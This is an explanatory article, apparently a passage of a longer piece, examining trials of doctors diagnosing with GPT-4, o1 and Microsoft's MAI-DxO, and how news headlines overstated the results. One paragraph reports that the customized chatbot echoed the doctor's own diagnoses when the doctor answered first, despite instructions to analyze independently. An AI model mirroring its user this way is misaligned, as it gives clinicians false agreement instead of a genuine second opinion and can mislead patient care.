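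The 2024 trial also fits the analysis of 106 human-AI experiments that Emanuel and his co-authors cite, in which people working with an AI that outperformed them did worse than the AI alone. But doctors can do worse than the model and still do better with it than without it, as Chanda's doctors did. Emanuel and his co-authors partly blame distrust of algorithms, and epocrates reports their figure that 75% of studies on algorithmic advice found some aversion to it, most strongly among experts.

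### Trials of training and of who answers first

If training is the remedy, doctors who have had it should do better with a chatbot than without one. One trial, also in Pakistan, tested such doctors. LUMS, the university whose professor Ihsan Ayyub Qazi led the trial, reports that among the 58 participants, those with GPT-4o averaged 71% on diagnostic reasoning, against 43% for those with conventional resources.

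That is a gain of 28 points, compared with 2 in the American trial. But doctors in both groups had been trained to use LLMs, as the title of the preprint, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, indicates. The trial therefore measured how much the chatbot helps trained doctors, and without an untrained group it could not measure the effect of the training. The doctors without the chatbot also scored much lower than the Americans' 74%, which left more room to improve, and the trial used a newer model.

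Rodman, Chen and several of their colleagues tried changing the chatbot. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 doctors the same six cases as in 2024 and a version of GPT-4 with built-in instructions. The chatbot analyzed the case, compared its analysis with the doctor's, listed where they disagreed and criticized each diagnosis. A member of the research team also showed the doctors how to paste in the whole case. The study thus tried to address both doctors' underuse of the chatbot and their overriding of its answers.

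Doctors who saw the AI's analysis before answering averaged 85%. Those who answered first and then consulted it averaged 82%, up from 75% for their first answers. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly higher than either group. The improvement over 2024 is encouraging, but the effects of the new instructions and the demonstration cannot be separated in this trial. The doctors were also more used to AI than those in 2024. Some of the rise from 75% to 82% may come from looking at a case twice.

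The doctors were willing to listen to the AI. Of those who answered before seeing its analysis, 14 never chatted with it beyond the required input, but all 14 still changed something after reading the analysis. Across that group, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

Seeing the AI first made no clear difference to the doctors' total score (3 points higher, with an interval from −1.7 to 7.6), but it raised their score on the final diagnosis and next steps by 8.9 points (1.1 to 16). That would fit Rodman's view if doctors find it harder to change their minds once they have committed to an answer. However, Everett and colleagues also suspect that AI advice, right or wrong, is more persuasive when it comes first.

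They also found that when the doctor went first, the AI tended to echo what the doctor had written, even though it was supposed to analyze the case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had answered first, compared with 3% when the AI had. A doctor in the 2024 trial who typed in a suspected diagnosis may likewise have got agreement instead of a second opinion, although nobody has reported checking the logs for this.

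### Rodman's advice to doctors

Only 8 of the 50 doctors in the 2024 trial used chatbots every week. In an interview for WNYC's *A Doctor's Guide to AI Medical Advice* (2026), Rodman said that roughly two-thirds of doctors in surveys use AI weekly, a figure that probably includes software that only writes up visits. Unfamiliarity is now less likely to hold doctors back, and his warnings in that interview are about relying on AI too much.

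He told WNYC that doctors must verify complex information from a chatbot, because it can invent things or misrepresent a paper. He was more worried about young doctors. Those who hand much of their thinking to AI early in their careers "may never gain those abilities", he said, and may then be unable to recognize advice that makes no sense. They would lose the skill of picking the right side when they and the chatbot disagree. Jeffrey Linder, an internal medicine specialist at Northwestern University, put the worry more bluntly in Kolata's *A.I. Is Making Doctors Answer a Question* (2026), saying that the last thing anyone wants is "a stupid A.I.-dependent doctor".

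In Harvard Gazette's *Should you ask ChatGPT for medical advice?*, which is about patients, Rodman cited a study in which LLMs identified medical conditions well on their own but did much worse in conversation with real people. He concluded that the clarity of a person's questions matters a lot. This is closer to Chen's explanation of the 2024 result than to Rodman's own. Rodman did not return to doctors' overconfidence in that article or in the WNYC interview.

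He and Zwaan have since argued in a 2026 editorial, summarized in *Human AI dyads need new evaluation models*, that researchers should test whether a doctor with AI does better than the doctor alone, instead of looking for flaws in the model by itself. They accept that automation bias is a risk when a system performs well, and suggest that a visibly imperfect answer may sometimes be useful because it makes the doctor stop and think.

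## Did the headlines claim more than the studies show?

The Times headline about chatbots defeating doctors had a basis in the 2024 trial, in which GPT-4 outscored them. But the headline's phrase "diagnosing illness" suggests work with patients, and the trial tested answers about written cases. When Rodman's group published a study of emergency-room (ER) records in 2026, several news outlets made a clearer mistake by reporting that AI had beaten ER doctors. The study had compared the AI with internists.

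### Clinicians had already gathered the facts

The vignette of the man with cholesterol embolism mentions his recent angioplasty and heparin treatment. A real patient might say only that his legs hurt when he walks. Someone would then have to ask about recent procedures, examine him and order the blood tests that suggest a kidney problem. GPT-4 did none of this in the trial. In *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, Toma and Yusupov (2026) call comparisons of AI and physicians on vignettes a "false equivalency".

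The doctors in the trial worked from the same vignettes as GPT-4, so neither had to gather the facts. The cases were real and unpublished, so GPT-4 is unlikely to have memorized them. Apart from the uneven prompting, the trial was a reasonable comparison of how GPT-4 and doctors reason from a prepared case. It cannot show who would do better with a patient, because it left out everyday clinical skills such as questioning and examining people.

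A study by Oxford researchers shows how much can depend on who supplies the facts. The American Academy of Family Physicians summarizes it in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. The researchers gave 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom detailed medical scenarios, 10 in all, and randomly assigned each person to use one of three chatbots or their usual source, typically a search engine.

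When the researchers entered the full scenarios themselves, the chatbots identified 95% of the conditions and recommended the right management 56% of the time. When participants described the scenarios to the chatbots, those figures fell to 34% and 44%, no better than in the group without chatbots. Andrew Bean, one of the researchers, said in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that people "don't know what they are supposed to be telling the model". In *AI medical chatbots* (2026), Salisbury compares the result to a drug that works in a test tube but not in a patient.

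The Oxford study is only indirect evidence about the 2024 trial, because it had no group of doctors, and a doctor would probably give a chatbot a better summary than a member of the public would. It also tested models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+), and newer chatbots may be better at asking for missing details. But it is directly relevant to anyone who read the Times headline and decided to ask ChatGPT about their own symptoms, because a high score on complete cases was a poor guide to how much the chatbot would help them.

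### Six cases are a small test

Running GPT-4 three times on the same six cases can show whether it answers consistently, but not how well it would do on other cases. Later high scores from Everett's customized GPT-4 and OpenAI's newer o1-preview only partly solve this problem, because they came from the same six cases.

Goh and colleagues defend the number by noting that medical licensing and skills exams also use small, varied sets of cases. This is a better defense of the doctors' scores than of GPT-4's, because examiners have decades of experience with what a few exam cases reveal about a doctor, and nobody had comparable experience with GPT-4 in 2023.

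Larger sets of cases provide better evidence. Rodman's group tested o1-preview on 143 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), published in Science on April 30. The model's list of possible diagnoses included the correct one 78% of the time. On 70 of the cases, o1-preview listed the exact diagnosis or a very close one 89% of the time, compared with 73% for GPT-4 in an earlier study. So GPT-4's strong performance was not limited to the six vignettes.

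The journal had published these cases, so o1-preview might have seen some of them in training. The researchers compared its results on cases from before and after its training data ended. The model found the correct diagnosis in 80% of the older cases and 74% of the newer ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. Gustavo Carneiro, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, said in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that this result makes memorization unlikely but cannot rule it out. He thinks only a prospective study, which would follow new patients as they arrive, could settle whether the model had memorized cases.

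### Rubric points became correct diagnoses

GPT-4 earned 92% of the available points. Fox 29 misreported the Times's version of this figure as "90% accuracy in diagnosing the conditions", and Newser made the same mistake.

Eleven days after Kolata's article went online, ICT&Health's *ChatGPT outperformed doctors again?* (2024) warned that sensational headlines about AI and doctors distract from useful debate, but it also claimed more than the study showed. Its main argument was sound: doctors also have to weigh a patient's circumstances, manage risks and motivate people, and a test of written cases covers little of that. But it described the scores, 74% and 76% for the doctors and 90% for GPT-4, as "diagnostic accuracy". It also suggested that the result showed AI's value for rare conditions, although the researchers had avoided exceedingly rare diseases when they chose the cases.

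GPT-4's lead of about three marks cannot have come from final diagnoses alone, since the final diagnosis was worth only two. The main paper gives GPT-4's total score when it worked alone, but not how many final diagnoses it got right, so readers cannot use it to check the headline's claim. According to Stanford HAI, Chen has suggested that doctors might lose marks on other parts of their answers because they may not bother to write out their reasoning when they are sure of a diagnosis.

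The rubric was a legitimate choice, and GPT-4's answers scored higher on it under blind grading. But a headline about diagnosing illness needed a count of correct diagnoses to support it.

The trial also did not measure whether patients would benefit from GPT-4's advice. This limitation applies equally to the doctors' scores, so it is not evidence that the doctors did better.

The scores also soon became outdated. On the five cases from the group's management trial, Brodeur and colleagues report a median score of 89% for o1-preview, more than twice GPT-4's. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, two months before the Times published its headline. The headline claimed more than the trial it covered had shown, but that trial was already a poor guide to the limits of AI.

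### Records from real emergency patients

The 2026 Science study answered some of these objections with records from the ER at Beth Israel Deaconess. The researchers randomly selected patients who had come in during a two-week period and been admitted to a general medical ward or intensive care. The published analysis covers 76 of them.

The researchers took each patient's record as it stood at three points: when a nurse first assessed how urgent the case was (triage), after an ER doctor's evaluation, and on admission. At each point, two experienced internists and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1 (the full version of o1-preview), each listed up to five possible diagnoses using the same information.

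Rodman and his colleague Zahir Kanjee had worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the whole record, including follow-up visits. They then graded the lists without knowing who or what had produced them. The table shows how often a list contained the final diagnosis or something very close to it, with the number of patients in brackets.

| Point in the patient's care | o1 | First internist | Second internist |
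|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67% (51) | 55% (42) | 50% (38) |
| After the ER doctor's evaluation | 72% (55) | 62% (47) | 53% (40) |
| Admission | 82% (62) | 79% (60) | 70% (53) |

The researchers found significant differences at the first two points but not at admission, where o1 was only two patients ahead of the better internist. The comparison included just two doctors, so the size of the lead also depends heavily on who they were.

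This experiment answers the vignette objection much better than anything in the 2024 trial. It used records from ordinary admissions instead of a collection of test cases, and nobody had edited them into neat summaries. The blinding was also more convincing. Software put all the lists into the same format, and when asked to guess their source, one grader answered "can't tell" for 84% of them and the other for 94%. The grading was less consistent, since the two graders agreed on only 54% of their initial scores and settled the rest by discussion.

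But hospital staff had still gathered the information in the records. Brodeur and colleagues explain in the preprint that the second set of records included the ER doctor's own account of their reasoning, and the third included the admitting team's assessment and plan. By admission, o1 and the two internists could therefore read what the treating doctors thought was wrong. The triage records contained much less of this, although they included a presumptive diagnosis. The triage result is therefore the most informative of the three, and it also showed the largest gap between o1 and the internists.

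*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 vignettes and found that the models consistently did worst at listing possible diagnoses. This doesn't contradict o1's lead at triage in the ER study, because the paper compared the models' performance across tasks, not with that of doctors. A model can do worse at early diagnosis than at its other tasks and still do better at it than a doctor. In the ER study, o1 and both internists all had their lowest scores at triage.

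The test used only text, so neither o1 nor the internists could see how ill a patient looked or hear how they spoke. Wei Xing, of the University of Sheffield, told the Science Media Centre that the paper also lacks an analysis of which patients o1 got wrong. An average score would not show whether its mistakes were concentrated among, for example, older people or those who do not speak English.

The researchers became more cautious between the preprint and the published paper. In the preprint, they claimed "consistent superhuman performance in every experiment". In the Science version, they removed "superhuman" from the title and conclusions and described the ER experiment as a proof of concept.

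### Reports that AI beat ER doctors

Some of the exaggeration came from the press release, which opened with the claim that AI had "outperformed human doctors in emergency room decisions". Carneiro called this "too optimistic", because o1 suggested diagnoses from records and made no decisions about patients in real time.

NPR originally said in its headline that AI had outperformed ER doctors. On May 1, the day after the study came out, NPR issued a correction explaining that the doctors practiced internal medicine. Member station WRVO's copy, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), has the new headline and the correction, but its photo caption still reads "Researchers tested an AI model against ER doctors".

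Kristen Panthagani, a doctor training in emergency medicine, objected to the headlines in her newsletter post *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* She pointed out that ER doctors have far more practice than internists at working from very little information. The two internists trailed o1 at the stages ER doctors normally handle, and the gap closed at admission, when internists usually take over. That pattern fits her argument, but the gap could also have closed because the records by then contained the treating doctors' conclusions, which helped everyone do better.

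Panthagani's second objection was that ER doctors first look for anything that could kill the patient, rather than mainly trying to guess the final diagnosis. If an ER doctor could list only five possible diagnoses for someone with chest pain, they might include several rare but deadly conditions and leave out heartburn. If the patient did have heartburn, that list would fail under the study's scoring, even though the doctor had checked for the right dangers. She would rather know how often an AI misses deadly conditions.

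Brodeur and colleagues did measure something close to this in another experiment, using 18 teaching cases. At triage, o1-preview's lists included a median of 92% of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, which was not significantly better than GPT-4 or the doctors. The researchers also acknowledge that ER decisions often center on urgency, immediate treatment and where to send the patient next, so Panthagani's criticism applies more to the headlines than to the paper.

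TechCrunch also changed its headline. The new one, *In Harvard study, AI offered more accurate emergency room diagnoses*, ends with "than two human doctors" instead of referring to ER doctors. Panthagani noted that the site had also added some of her comments to the story. On May 4, Fortune (2026) still used an ambiguous headline about out-diagnosing "physicians in the ER", though its article correctly called them internal medicine physicians.

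SAN's *AI outperforms doctors in diagnosis tests* made an error similar to the confusion over the 2024 score. It reported that the AI "got the correct diagnosis 67% of the time" at triage, but that figure counts cases in which o1 included the diagnosis, or a very close one, anywhere in a list of up to five. For comparison, o1-preview listed the correct answer in 78% of the New England Journal cases but ranked it first in only 52%.

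SAN quotes Rodman as feeling "a little bit queasy about how some of these results might be used" and warning that no one should conclude that "we do not need doctors". Yet he also told NPR that the model "works for making diagnoses in the real world". The study used real patient records, but o1 never advised anyone who was treating these patients, so the study could not establish how well it would work in an ER. Rodman conceded to NPR that o1 would probably have been less impressive with the records of someone who had spent a month in the hospital.

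He was more careful in June, when he spoke to Narang (2026) for *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* He said the study showed that the models' diagnostic performance was not just an artifact of vignettes, but he added that deploying them would not necessarily improve care. He envisioned using them as a "second set of eyes" to warn doctors when they might be heading in the wrong direction. He thought LLMs were good at questioning patients and interpreting information a doctor had selected, but still bad at other parts of the investigation, such as examining the patient, searching the medical record and calling people for more information.

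### An AI that chose its own questions and tests

Microsoft has tested AI on another part of the investigation, deciding what to ask and which tests to order. Its system, MAI-DxO, guides existing language models through a diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes the test, which used 304 New England Journal cases converted into step-by-step encounters. The AI or a doctor asks questions, orders tests and decides when there is enough evidence for a final diagnosis. A separate language model has the full case and reveals information only on request.

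Microsoft reported in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) that MAI-DxO diagnosed up to 85% of these cases correctly, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians. On October 22, 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard New England Journal cases, compared with 36% for the physicians, who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians scored 47%.

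The patients were still simulated. A language model with a complete case file can answer every question clearly, whereas a frightened or confused person may not, and Salisbury notes that chatbots do better with AI-simulated patients than with real people. But MAI-DxO had to find the important facts itself, and on the hardest cases it was right more than twice as often as the doctors. GPT-4's dependence on a prepared summary in 2024 is therefore a reason to doubt the Times headline, but no longer a good reason to doubt that AI can work through a case from the beginning.
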